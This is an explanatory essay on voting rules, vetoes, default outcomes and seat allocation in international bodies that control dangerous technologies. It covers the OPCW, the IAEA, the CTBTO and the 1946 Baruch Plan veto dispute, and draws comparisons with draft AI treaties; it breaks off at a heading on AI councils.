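# Seats, votes, vetoes and dispute settlement in the joint control of a dangerous technology

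## The decisions states must share, and the words for making them

Under joint control of a dangerous technology, several states accept common rules for something that could do great harm and set up a body to apply those rules to all of them. States have built such arrangements for nuclear energy and chemical weapons, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers drafted some for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The rules limit plutonium in one treaty, nerve agents in another, and computing power in the AI drafts, but the decision-making procedures and institutions vary much less. Drafters have to settle who sits on the governing body, how votes count, what a single member can block, who rules on an alleged violation, and what happens if a powerful member ignores the ruling.

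### What there is to decide

No treaty settles everything when it is signed, so its members keep making decisions for as long as it lasts. It helps to distinguish six kinds of decision, because a voting rule that suits one kind can suit another badly.

Some activities need a permit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a treaty led by the United States and China to stop anyone building AI far more capable than people. The treaty would restrict training runs, the computations by which AI systems learn, according to their size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP may begin only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site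 approve them in writing.

Technical limits like these become outdated, so somebody must be able to update them. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* has one procedure for amending the treaty and another for changing its technical annexes. Somebody must also be able to order inspections, including challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at another member's request.

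If inspectors report evidence of cheating, members must decide whether a state broke the rules and whether to punish it. They may agree that it cheated and still disagree over sanctions. The United Nations Charter puts these decisions in separate articles. Under Article 39, the Security Council determines whether a threat to the peace exists. Under Articles 41 and 42, it can cut off trade and communications or use armed force. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its Executive Council much weaker powers. Under *Article VIII*, the council can ask a member to correct the problem by a deadline, inform all the other members and recommend measures to them. It must refer cases of particular gravity and urgency to the United Nations.

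Lastly, members decide who may join and who must leave. On the Security Council's recommendation, the UN General Assembly can admit a state or expel a member that persistently violates the Charter. The Chemical Weapons Convention rules out expulsion, presumably because an expelled state would no longer be subject to inspection.

### Plenary, council and secretariat

These treaties mostly divide the work among a plenary, a smaller council and a secretariat, though the names vary confusingly. Every member state sits in the plenary, usually with one vote each. The plenary is called the Conference of the States Parties at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the chemical treaty, and the General Conference at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). At the UN it is the General Assembly. A yearly meeting of every member is no use in an emergency,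 so the council takes most decisions between meetings. The councils are the OPCW's Executive Council of 41 states, the IAEA's Board of Governors and the UN Security Council. The secretariat is the permanent staff, who inspect, analyse and report under a director-general. At both the OPCW and the IAEA, staff may not take instructions from any government.

Organizations with similar structures give final authority to different organs. At the OPCW, the Conference is the senior body; it elects the Executive Council and can issue guidelines to it. At the UN, the Security Council has more authority than the General Assembly on matters of peace and security. The Assembly can only make recommendations, and it may not make them on a dispute the Security Council is handling unless the Council asks, while all UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. The IAEA falls somewhere between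 the two. Under the IAEA Statute, the Board draws up the budget, and the General Conference can approve it or send it back with comments.

Scher and colleagues propose no plenary. Their Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China, which appoint and can recall the head of a technical secretariat. The council may choose other parties to join its debates. The argument for this design is that the treaty can adapt faster when fewer parties must agree to a change. The drawback is that every other signatory would live under the rules without a vote on them.

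### One proposal before ten members

Suppose ten states sit on a council, and one proposes lowering the limit on a dangerous activity. Six vote in favour, three vote against and one abstains. The council's voting rule determines whether the proposal passes.

Under unanimity every member must agree, so a proposed limit that three members oppose fails. Consensus means adoption without a formal objection, and the chair need not take a vote. The three opponents might dislike the limit but stay quiet, because objecting openly uses up goodwill. The limit then passes unless at least one of them is willing to object.

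A simple majority is more than half. If ten members vote on lowering a limit, with six in favor, three against and one abstaining, the proposal has a simple majority. A qualified majority is any required share above one half, such as two thirds. If the two-thirds rule counts only members "present and voting", the abstainer is excluded and the proposal passes with exactly two thirds, six votes of nine. It fails if the rule counts all members, because it then needs seven votes, and abstaining has the same effect as voting no. The blocking minority, the smallest group whose refusal stops a decision, is four members in that case.

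The OPCW uses both versions. Its Conference counts only members present and voting, while its Executive Council counts all 41 members, so 28 must vote in favour and any 14 can block a decision by abstaining. The Conference must also try for consensus first. If that fails, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours and works for agreement before the Conference can decide by a two-thirds majority. Procedural questions need only a simple majority in either organ, which could tempt a bare majority to relabel a hard question as procedure. To prevent this, a question whose label is disputed counts as substance unless the majority required for matters of substance decides otherwise.

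So far each state has had one vote. In weighted voting, members hold different numbers of votes, based for example on investment or use. Suppose one of the ten states holds 46 votes out of 100 and the other nine hold six each. If the big state is among the six supporters, the proposal gets 76 votes and clears any of the usual thresholds. If it is among the three opponents, the six supporters have only 36 votes and the proposal fails. A state's share of votes may differ greatly from its voting power, meaning how often its vote can change the result. Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first global satellite communications system, weighted votes by use of the network. The United States began with 60.1% of them, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

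With 46 votes, the big state needs only one ally to outvote the other eight states by simple majority. A double majority prevents this by requiring a proposal to win, in this case, both more than half of the votes and more than half of the members. The big state then needs five partners, and the small states can act without it only if all nine agree, which gives them 54 votes.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a rule of this kind for the joint development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and so decide most questions alone. In the main text, major decisions, such as when to deploy a system, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the nine founding states. The draft treaty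 in the appendix requires only two thirds of the votes, perhaps by mistake. The difference matters because the United States would need the agreement of five other founders under the main text, but under the draft treaty it could in principle get the extra votes from countries that joined later.

A veto is the power of one member to stop a decision that the others support. The UN Security Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A decision needs nine votes, and a permanent member can block any decision that isn't procedural by voting no. The United Nations' *Voting System* explains that a permanent member that is unhappy with a resolution can instead abstain and let it pass, provided it still gets nine votes. Even when all five permanent members agree,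 they need the votes of four elected members. The powers quarrelled over this veto in 1946, in the first talks on international control of atomic energy.

Formal votes can be rare. The OPCW says its Executive Council is generally guided by consensus in practice, and Forethought reports that Intelsat's members took most decisions unanimously, even though one of them held a majority of the votes. The voting rule still matters, because members can work out who would win a vote and probably bargain accordingly.

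### What happens when the body decides nothing

A voting rule sets the votes a body needs to act. The default outcome is what happens if the body reaches no decision. A member with a veto can preserve that outcome, whatever it is, by blocking a decision.

Even with the same council members and voting rule, a veto can either block a dangerous experiment or protect it, depending on the treaty's default. If the treaty forbids the experiment until the council approves it, a state with a veto can block it. If the treaty allows the experiment until the council forbids it, that state can use its veto to let it continue.

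The draft by Scher and colleagues contains both defaults. The default for training permits is cautious, since a run cannot go ahead if either the American or the Chinese inspectors withhold approval. For emergency limits, the head of the secretariat may change a threshold at once where inaction poses a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either country can block that approval. Either government alone can therefore stop a new training run or bring back the looser limit that the secretariat thought dangerous. The thirty-day limit may reassure the two powers that no official can bind them for long, but it also means that an emergency change can lapse while the danger continues.

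Leaving a rule unchanged can also weaken it. Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms and data quickly raise what an AI system can do for a given amount of training computation. A limit fixed at 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore allow more capable systems over time, so a member that blocks every update is in effect loosening the treaty.

Drafters can reverse a default so that an action goes ahead unless states vote to stop it. At the OPCW, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote against it. They must do so within twelve hours of receiving the request, according to IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*.

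### Two ways to go wrong

Under any of these rules, members can wrongly approve an action or wrongly block one. A higher voting threshold makes wrongful approval rarer but wrongful blocking more common.

A toy calculation illustrates the trade-off between passing sound proposals and blocking unsound ones. Suppose each of the ten members, judging independently, supports a sound proposal with probability 0.8 and an unsound one with probability 0.4 (both figures are invented). If *p* is the probability that a member votes in favour, the chance of getting at least *k* votes is the sum, for *j* from *k* to 10, of C(10, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁻ʲ, where C(10, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* members out of ten.

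| Votes needed, out of ten | Sound proposal fails | Unsound proposal passes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (simple majority) | 3% | 17% |
| 7 (two thirds) | 12% | 5% |
| 8 (three quarters) | 32% | 1% |
| 10 (unanimity) | 89% | 0.01% |

These percentages should not be applied to a real council, because real states do not judge independently, and a government that votes against an inspection of its own factory has not misjudged anything. However, the steep rise in rejected sound proposals under unanimity does carry over. In the calculation, moving from two thirds to unanimity nearly eliminates a 5% risk of wrongful action, but the members then reject nearly nine in ten sound proposals.

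Whether that trade-off is a bad one depends on the proposal. Many wrongful refusals might be tolerable when states are seeking permission to start something irreversible. The same rule would be ruinous for inspections, because a cheating state could block them with just one ally on the council or a seat of its own. If the default is reversed, so that an inspection proceeds unless eight of ten members object, the high threshold produces too many inspections instead of too few.

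### The main institutions

The two AI proposals at the bottom of the table are drafts by researchers, and no government has adopted either, so they lack the standing of the bodies above them. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and MIRI's *Summary* presents it as an example of what states might sign. The AGI plan's author calls it work in progress and does not currently intend to continue that line of research. By contrast, seventy states signed the IAEA's Statute on 26 October 1956, and Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), in *Atoms for Peace*, thought it remarkable that all 82 states at the founding conference had supported the text.

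| Body | Purpose | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Keeps international peace; can impose sanctions and authorise force | Charter of 1945 | Active |
| IAEA | Promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons | Statute signed 1956, in force 1957 | Active |
| OPCW | Carries out the ban on chemical weapons | Treaty in force 1997 | Active |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) | Would verify a ban on all nuclear test explosions | Treaty opened for signature 1996 | Treaty not in force; a preparatory commission runs the monitoring network |
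| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Coordinates export controls on nuclear materials and equipment | Formed after India's nuclear test of 1974 | Active, without a founding treaty |
| Intelsat | Built and ran a global satellite communications system | Interim agreements 1964, definitive agreements 1973 | Privatised in 2001 |
| MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues | Would halt development towards superintelligent AI | November 2025 | Researchers' draft |
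| "Intelsat for AGI", by Forethought | Would build AGI in a joint project led by the United States | January 2026 | Researcher's draft |

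## The quarrel over the veto in the 1946 atomic energy talks

Drafters who let members keep a veto must say which decisions it covers, because a state that can veto inspections can hide a violation, while a veto over penalties alone still lets the other members learn what it has done. Governments first argued over this distinction in the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly created in January 1946 to propose ways of limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses and removing atomic bombs from national arsenals. Its twelve members were the eleven states then on the Security Council, plus Canada.

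The veto had already shaped the commission's place in the UN. When the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed in December 1945 to propose the commission, the Soviet side insisted that it answer to the Security Council on security matters. *Negotiating International Control*, an official history from the US Department of Energy, explains that most members of the General Assembly were closer to Washington than to Moscow, but in the Security Council the Soviet Union could use its veto to block whatever it disliked.

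### The Acheson-Lilienthal authority

The American plan began as a report of March 1946 by a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. They wrote it for a committee chaired by Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied most of the ideas. The consultants doubted that inspectors could police atomic plants in national hands, because the processes for making peaceful fuel and bomb material are the same until a late stage. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could readily make bomb material, license safer work and do research. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), the consultants feared that an agency confined to enforcement would know too little to recognise new threats.

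International ownership makes a violation easier to spot. If only the Authority may run a dangerous plant, any such plant run by anyone else is a violation, and nobody has to work out what its operators intend.

The consultants thought of their scheme as a warning device. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, recounts one consultant's example, in which the ruler of an imaginary Ruritania sends soldiers to seize an Authority plant. He needs about a year to make a bomb, and in the meantime the other members go to war with him using conventional weapons, attacking the plant first. The report did not explain how the members would decide to go to war. The Department of Energy's historians attribute this omission to a wish not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, while Wu says the consultants thought sanctions too political a subject for a technical group, and both explanations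 could be true.

### Baruch's case against the veto

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan. Baruch thought a warning alone gave too little security and persuaded Truman to add punishment. On 14 June 1946 he proposed to the commission that the treaty fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material, seizing an Authority plant or obstructing the Authority's work. Under his proposal, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

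The argument of Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, the text of his speech, can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. States will not trust a bare ban on the bomb, and no country will give up a winning weapon without a guarantee of its safety.
2. Only swift and certain punishment of violators can provide that guarantee.
3. Under the UN Charter, punishment needs the agreement of all five permanent members.
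4. A state that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, so there is little time for debate.
5. **Therefore** the treaty must not let a veto protect a violator.

The first premise looks weaker now than it did during the talks. In *A forerunner of the NPT?*, Goldschmidt, a former scientific adviser to the French delegation, recalls helping to draft a 1948 statement that it was "completely unrealistic" to expect any nation to renounce atomic weapons without assurance that all the others would be prevented from making them. By February 1986, he notes, 127 states without nuclear weapons had done so by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). But none of those states had to give up an arsenal, as the United States would have, so the premise may still hold for a country that already has the weapon.

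The third premise was true, and the United States was partly responsible for that. According to Wu, American experts preparing the Charter had looked for a way to let the Security Council override a permanent member. They failed because the administration would not allow anyone to order American forces into action without American consent. Baruch's delegation replied that the new exception covered only atomic energy and that states would accept it freely by signing the treaty.

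The fourth premise supports Baruch's argument less than his warning that "To delay may be to die" suggests. A council without a veto can also debate for months, and a year is ample time to hold a vote. A veto is a problem because it can stop action altogether. Baruch therefore also needed the premise, which he didn't defend, that the other powers would punish the violator once the veto was removed.

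### Could any vote punish a great power?

Several people inside the US government rejected that premise. In April, before Baruch's speech, his colleague John Hancock recorded a talk with Oppenheimer in *Memorandum of Conversation*. Oppenheimer believed that Americans would act quickly if a foreign state broke the rules. Hancock doubted this, writing that everyone had known Germany and Japan were rearming and that he did not think official confirmation would have taken the United States to war. When Baruch's team met the Acheson and Lilienthal groups, both groups unanimously opposed sanctions, apparently because they thought them politically unworkable at the time. Baruch also asked the military chiefs. According to Wu, General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, while General Spaatz liked the idea.

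Acheson made the objection most fully on 2 November 1946, in a three-hour conversation that Ross recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation*. Everyone in the United States had the Soviet Union in mind as the violator. Acheson expected that if it broke the treaty, states would divide almost at once into two blocs of roughly equal strength, and war would follow. No marshal or sheriff could arrest a great power, so talk of automatic enforcement was "really paper talk". Enforcement would depend on whether governments were willing to act, and a voting rule could not settle that for them.

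This seems right about force, but a majority decision could still give willing states legal cover and help them act together. It could also matter when a small state cheats under a great power's protection, a case Acheson set aside because small powers were "not our problem". Even so, he told Ross that the treaty needed an enforcement system, but that the United States should not rely on it too heavily. On this view, Baruch's clause had some value, though probably too little to justify making it a condition of agreement.

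By then Baruch's staff were looking for another way to deal with the veto. Article 51 of the Charter recognises a right of self-defence against armed attack, which states can use without waiting for the Security Council to vote. An American memorandum of July 1946 suggested that the atomic treaty might define "armed attack" broadly enough to include some of the preparations for one. That would have been an early way round the veto that did not require anyone to give it up. Acheson did not think the idea very important.

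### Whose majority?

Without a veto, a majority could decide on punishment, and the Soviet Union had good reason to worry about who would control that majority. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, defended the veto on 19 June, when he presented the Soviet proposal. In July he said that Moscow could not accept any weakening of great-power unanimity on questions of peace and security. Goldschmidt points out that the veto had been a major condition of Soviet membership in the UN only a year earlier.

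The Soviet Union was heavily outnumbered on the twelve-member commission. Goldschmidt counts Poland as its only supporter and says the nine other members leaned towards the United States. Under a two-thirds rule, eight votes would pass a decision and five would block it, but the Soviet side had only two. Even a rule requiring ten votes would have let the other members punish the Soviet Union over its objection. A threshold of eleven would have protected it only while Poland stayed loyal, and a threshold of twelve would have protected it even without Poland.

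The Soviet delegate Andrei Vyshinsky made the same complaint in the General Assembly in 1948. According to a summary of the debate held by the National Library of New Zealand, he described the proposed agency as a trust that the United States would dominate "through the voting majority on which they could always count". That autumn the Assembly approved the American-backed plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions.

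It is unclear whether those votes reflected conviction. After Baruch's speech, Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were privately calling the veto clause "unrealistic". In November Acheson doubted that Baruch had the ten votes he was counting on, and said he had definite information that the British disagreed. Eight weeks later Britain voted for the plan. The final wording or Soviet behaviour may have won the British over, but if they set aside private doubts to vote with Washington, they were doing what Moscow was complaining about.

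While asking the Soviet Union to accept majority decisions on punishment, American officials considered keeping a veto over their own disarmament. In August 1946 Baruch's delegation met American officers to discuss when the United States would dispose of its bombs. The State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946) show General Kenney suggesting that the Military Staff Committee, where the five permanent members' military chiefs sit, should check whether the conditions for each stage had been met. Because the committee reported to the Security Council, this would have "the merit of retaining the veto". Ferdinand Eberstadt, one of Baruch's delegates, thought this was a very good idea, at least for certain conditions. Hancock was not sure the delegation should raise it formally.

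### The vote of 30 December 1946

By November Baruch wanted a vote that would force the Soviet Union to take a public position. *Memorandum of Conversation* (Lindsay, 1946) records that Acheson and two of Baruch's aides discussed a softer option, an interim report that all twelve members could accept because it would list the points of agreement and then set out the two rival positions. The Soviet Union would not have to reject the American plan publicly and might find it easier to change its mind later.

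Baruch introduced a resolution containing his own conclusions on 5 December, and Gromyko sent the text to Moscow (*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946). In that version, the permanent members "should agree not to use their right of veto" to protect a violator, so they would keep the right but promise not to use it. Other delegations tried to soften the language, and the final report went further in law, though in more general language, by denying any "legal right, by 'veto' or otherwise" that would shield a wilful violator from the consequences.

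Under a separate passage, the unanimity rule was to "have no relation to the work of the international control agency". No government could veto the agency's performance of its duties under the treaty or use a veto to obstruct inspection. The report thus barred vetoes over both operations and punishment, and a state could in principle accept the first bar and reject the second.

The commission adopted the report on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) covered the meeting for the New York Herald Tribune in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The Dutch delegate suggested a separate vote on the veto clauses, to show how much the members agreed on otherwise, but did not press the idea. The members therefore voted on the whole report at once, so the count does not show how many would have supported the veto clauses alone.

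The report was only a recommendation to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto. The Council sent the subject back to the commission in March 1947, and in the summer of 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving all the commission's reports. Even without that veto, the Soviet Union could have refused to sign the treaty. Baruch's resolution provided that the control system would start only once the states necessary to its success had ratified the treaty. Any state whose participation a treaty requires can therefore prevent it from taking effect, even if the drafters remove the veto from the treaty's organs.

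### How far Moscow moved on inspection

Gromyko's first proposal, in June 1946, had no international inspectors and in effect left each government to police itself. States would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months and pass national laws to punish violators. A committee would study ways of ensuring compliance.

The Soviet position then shifted, as documents from Stalin's papers in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* help to show. On 12 October the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors that they seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, asked Stalin to approve a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council system. Stalin agreed two days later. Kihss reports that during that autumn's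 Assembly debates Molotov also accepted that there should be no veto over day-to-day operations.

Gromyko repeated the concession on the day of the December vote. He called it "indisputable" that the inspection bodies should work under their own rules and decide by majority "in appropriate cases". He still insisted on a veto over sanctions.

In June 1947 he presented a fuller plan. An International Control Commission, with the same member states as the Atomic Energy Commission, would set its own rules of procedure and periodically inspect mines and plants. It could carry out special investigations of suspected violations, but it could only recommend that the Security Council act against violators, and a permanent member could veto that action. If Acheson was right that enforcement depended on governments' willingness to act, a reliable report of a violation was more useful to them than a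 veto-free vote on how to respond.

But the inspections might not have been reliable. Nobody had defined the "appropriate cases" for majority decisions, and Gromyko's government rejected continuous inspection, arguing that it would turn into management. Acheson would not have been satisfied either, because he had told Ross that visiting inspectors could detect bomb-making only in its last stages, when it was too late, and that international staff had to run the mines and plants. The IAEA, the weaker successor founded in 1957, nevertheless inspects plants under national control, much as Gromyko proposed.

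Wu, drawing on Bechhoefer's history, suggests that Baruch missed a chance to bargain over the "appropriate cases". The delegates could have discussed the control commission's powers, a less sensitive subject than the veto. Wu dates the opportunity to a Soviet amendment of 1947 and blames Baruch's refusal to accept less than his original proposal, but Baruch had left his post on 4 January 1947. The criticism better fits the meeting of 30 December 1946, when Gromyko used nearly the same words and Baruch responded by moving that the commission adopt the report.

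### Cause or pretext?

The two governments also disagreed about whether disarmament or control should come first, and this dispute would have remained even if Baruch had dropped his veto clause. Moscow wanted the ban on atomic weapons in force before it accepted a control treaty, while Washington wanted controls working before it gave up its bombs. According to Goldschmidt, Soviet leaders relied on the secrecy of their military and industrial sites as protection against an American atomic attack, and feared that inspectors would learn where those sites were. The United States was demobilising its army and relied on its bombs, about half a dozen in mid-1946, to offset Soviet divisions in Europe.

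Neither side offered the other much reassurance. At the August meeting with Baruch's delegation, Admiral Turner stressed that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy its bombs, and General Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, estimated that the stages of transition would take at least five years. The United States was asking the Soviet Union to open its territory years before it could be sure of American disarmament, while the Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm with no assurance that a control treaty would follow. By the autumn of 1948 Vyshinsky was offering to bring in prohibition and control at the same time, but he still objected to an agency that could act against violators by majority vote.

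Stalin's papers and the timing of the Soviet bomb programme make it hard to treat the veto as the decisive obstacle. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The first Soviet reactor started up in late December 1946, less than a week before the commission voted. The Wilson Center's commentary reads the cables as an attempt to deny Washington any political advantage from its atomic monopoly by offering a coherent alternative. It cautions that Stalin and Molotov may not have thought agreement possible or desirable. Some forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

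This evidence is limited because the cables mostly concern wording and tactics over three months, and Gromyko's remark is a recollection. Summerscales also writes, without citing a document, that the Soviets were "cautiously interested" in the Acheson-Lilienthal report before Baruch changed it. But Oppenheimer had told Hancock in April, before Baruch added the veto clause, that the proposed system was "entirely incompatible" with the Soviet one. In June 1947 Gromyko attacked international ownership and management themselves as "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", an objection he would have had under any voting rule.

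The veto clause therefore probably did not cause the failure. The Soviet objection may well have been sincere, since Moscow would have been outvoted, but it also gave Moscow a respectable reason to reject a plan it opposed on other grounds. Wu reports Bechhoefer's complaint that Baruch had let the Soviets oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". They could defend the UN Charter instead of explaining how much inspection they would allow.

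Goldschmidt thought at the time that the 1947 Soviet plan had raised the odds of a general agreement from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. The commission's majority never treated the plan as a basis for negotiation, and the commission rejected it by nine votes to two in April 1948. He later doubted that either power would have renounced the bomb by then, but wondered whether serious talks might have led to an early non-proliferation treaty, with only two nuclear powers and a limited number of bombs.

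## Allocating seats

The Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto in 1946 partly because it was heavily outnumbered on the Atomic Energy Commission. Drafters therefore have to negotiate seats and voting rules together, since no government can tell whether a two-thirds rule is safe until it knows who will be voting.

Only council seats are scarce. The IAEA has about 180 members and 35 council seats, and the OPCW has 193 members and 41 seats, so at any time roughly four members in five are subject to council decisions on which they had no vote.

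### What earns a state a seat

One basis for allocating seats is technical capability. States that already have the technology can understand the inspectors' reports and lend experts, and they could make the treaty fail by staying out. But this rewards states for acquiring the dangerous technology, and it puts some of the governments with the most to hide on the body that judges violations.

Seats can be allocated according to how much money each state contributes. Money is relatively easy to measure, and a state that gets a seat in return for paying has a reason to keep paying. But poor states lose out under this rule, and a large contributor can threaten to withhold its money whenever it dislikes a council decision.

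Giving seats to the states that would suffer the harm is probably the fairest approach, but it is difficult to turn into a rule. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI could not be left to a handful of countries or companies and that "every nation needs a seat at the table," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). If every state is exposed, though, exposure is no basis for choosing 35 states out of 180. It might be one for a technology with more local effects. Even the chemical weapons treaty reserves no seats for past victims. Iran, which Iraq attacked with chemical weapons in the 1980s, has to compete for one of the Asian seats like its neighbours.

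Most treaties default to allocating seats by region. Regional quotas guarantee every continent representation and let neighbours divide the seats among themselves. But they require everyone to agree on how states are divided into regions, and a state that its neighbours refuse to accept may be unable to get a seat on the council.

Finally, drafters can treat all states as equals and let them take turns on the council. This gives small states a reason to accept the council's authority. But strict rotation would regularly remove the states whose cooperation matters most, so the councils below all combine it with another method.

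### Three councils that mix the grounds

Article VI of the IAEA Statute sets out two ways to fill the Board's 35 seats. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes uranium production. The Statute divides the world into eight areas, and the Board adds the most advanced member from any area that has none of the ten. In practice this brings the number of designated members to thirteen. The General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms under regional quotas. An elected member must wait out a term before it can win the same kind of seat again.

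The leading nuclear states thus have something close to permanent seats, although the Statute does not name them. If another state overtakes one of them, the Board can designate the newcomer without amending the Statute. But the Statute does not define "most advanced", and the sitting members decide which states qualify. In 1977 the Board replaced South Africa, which had the most developed nuclear industry in Africa, with Egypt, largely because members objected to apartheid. South Africa later built six nuclear weapons outside the agency's inspections, though it would probably have done so even if it had kept its seat.

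The chemical treaty allocates seats by region first. When members choose the 41-seat Executive Council, they must consider fair geographical spread, the importance of the chemical industry, and political and security interests. The OPCW publishes the regional shares, and Article VIII of the treaty sets how many seats in each region should "as a rule" go to the states with the most significant chemical industries.

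| Regional group | Seats | Of which, as a rule, for the largest chemical industries |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others | 10 | 5 |
| Alternating between Asia and Latin America | 1 | none |

Sixteen of the 41 seats therefore go to states because of their chemical industries. This is presumably because inspectors visit ordinary chemical factories as well as weapons sites, so the states with the most factories face the most intrusion and worry most about trade secrets.

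The regional shares also favour some states over others. The Western group, which includes the United States, Canada and Australia, has about thirty members and ten seats. Africa has more than fifty members and nine seats, so an African state can expect to sit about half as often as a Western one.

The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 has the most elaborate formula. Its organisation, the CTBTO, would have an Executive Council of 51 states: ten from Africa; ten from North America and Western Europe; nine from Latin America and the Caribbean; eight from South East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East; seven from Eastern Europe; and seven from the Middle East and South Asia. At least a third of each region's seats (20 in total, rounding up by region) would go to states with relevant nuclear capabilities. In choosing them, a region could also consider how many monitoring stations a state hosts,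 its expertise in monitoring, and how much it pays into the budget.

In each region, one more seat would go to the state that had waited longest, with ties broken by English alphabetical order. This would protect small states that could never win an election, while taking only six of the 51 seats from larger ones. Regions would fill the remaining seats by rotation or election. The formula seems a sensible compromise, but it is untested because the treaty is still not in force and the council has never met.

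### When a major power loses its seat

The industry criterion at the OPCW is weaker than the IAEA's designation of advanced states. Russia has the largest chemical industry in Eastern Europe, but the treaty recommends allocating only one of the region's seats on that basis, and only "as a rule". Russia had never lost its place on the Executive Council until autumn 2023, when the Conference filled three Eastern European seats by secret ballot and chose Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania. Russia ran again in 2024 and lost.

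*For Russia, a Year of Setbacks at the OPCW* (2024) gives the fullest account of the first defeat. It is a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that wants the OPCW to suspend Russia's voting rights. An official close to the OPCW told FDD that in March 2023, when Romania was standing unopposed to chair the council, Russia asked for a promise of its own re-election in exchange for its vote. The other members refused. In May Russia lost another secret ballot, for a vice-chair's post at the treaty's five-yearly review conference.

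The seat had not given Russia much power to stop decisions. In October 2023, when Russia forced the council to vote on the budget, 34 members voted in favour, four voted against and three abstained. The seven noes and abstentions were half the number needed to block the budget. The seat was more useful to Russia for delaying business and bargaining, and as a mark of rank.

Russia could still obstruct after losing its seat. At the May review conference, Russia and its partners blocked the final document, which needed consensus. At the Conference that voted Russia off the council, the same bloc forced another vote on the budget and lost 98 to 8.

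FDD suggests that Russia had obstructed less in 2022 and 2023, possibly to protect its seat. If this guess is right, the prospect of an election restrained Russia, and defeat would weaken that restraint because a state without a seat has less to lose by obstructing. FDD wanted members to keep Russia off the council in 2024 and also threaten it with suspension. That makes sense if the council's main job is to judge Russia, but Russia could more easily dismiss an adverse finding by a council on which it had no vote.

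Russia kept its seat on the IAEA Board after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, even while its troops occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, because the Board continued to designate it as one of the most advanced nuclear states. Ukraine's supporters had reason to find this galling, but a treaty that cannot work without a particular power probably should not let that power lose its seat in an ordinary election. Drafters can guarantee a seat without granting a veto, which is a much larger concession.

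### Why the number of seats rarely changes

The IAEA's attempts to change its allocation of seats suggest that a bad allocation can be slow to correct. In 1984, the year China joined, the General Conference approved an increase from nine to ten in the number of seats for the most advanced states. This small amendment took more than five years to come into force.

In October 1999 the Conference approved a larger change, from 35 seats to 43. The agency had gained many members, and most regions wanted more places. Under the Statute, an amendment takes effect only when two thirds of all members have accepted it through their own constitutional procedures. Twenty-five years later, fewer than two thirds had accepted this one.

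The agency has about 180 members, so the amendment needs some 120 acceptances to enter into force. Every state that joins raises the target, so the membership growth that made the amendment desirable also makes it harder to bring into force. Most governments have little reason to hurry, because a state that ratifies gets only a slightly better chance of an occasional seat, and the amendment would dilute the votes of states already on the Board.

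The 1999 amendment's second condition may be harder to meet. The Board and the Conference must each approve, by 90% of those voting, a list that places every member in one of the regions. Israel belongs to no regional group at the IAEA and so cannot in practice win an elected seat. Its neighbours would have to accept it in a group or give up the extra seats. The drafters of the test ban treaty tried to avoid this dispute by listing each region's members in an annex, with Israel in the Middle East and South Asia. Iran objected to that placement in 1996.

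This favours writing a criterion into a treaty rather than a list of names or a fixed number of seats. The Board can respond to a change in who is most advanced at its next annual designation, whereas adding a single seat took years.

### Three draft councils for AI

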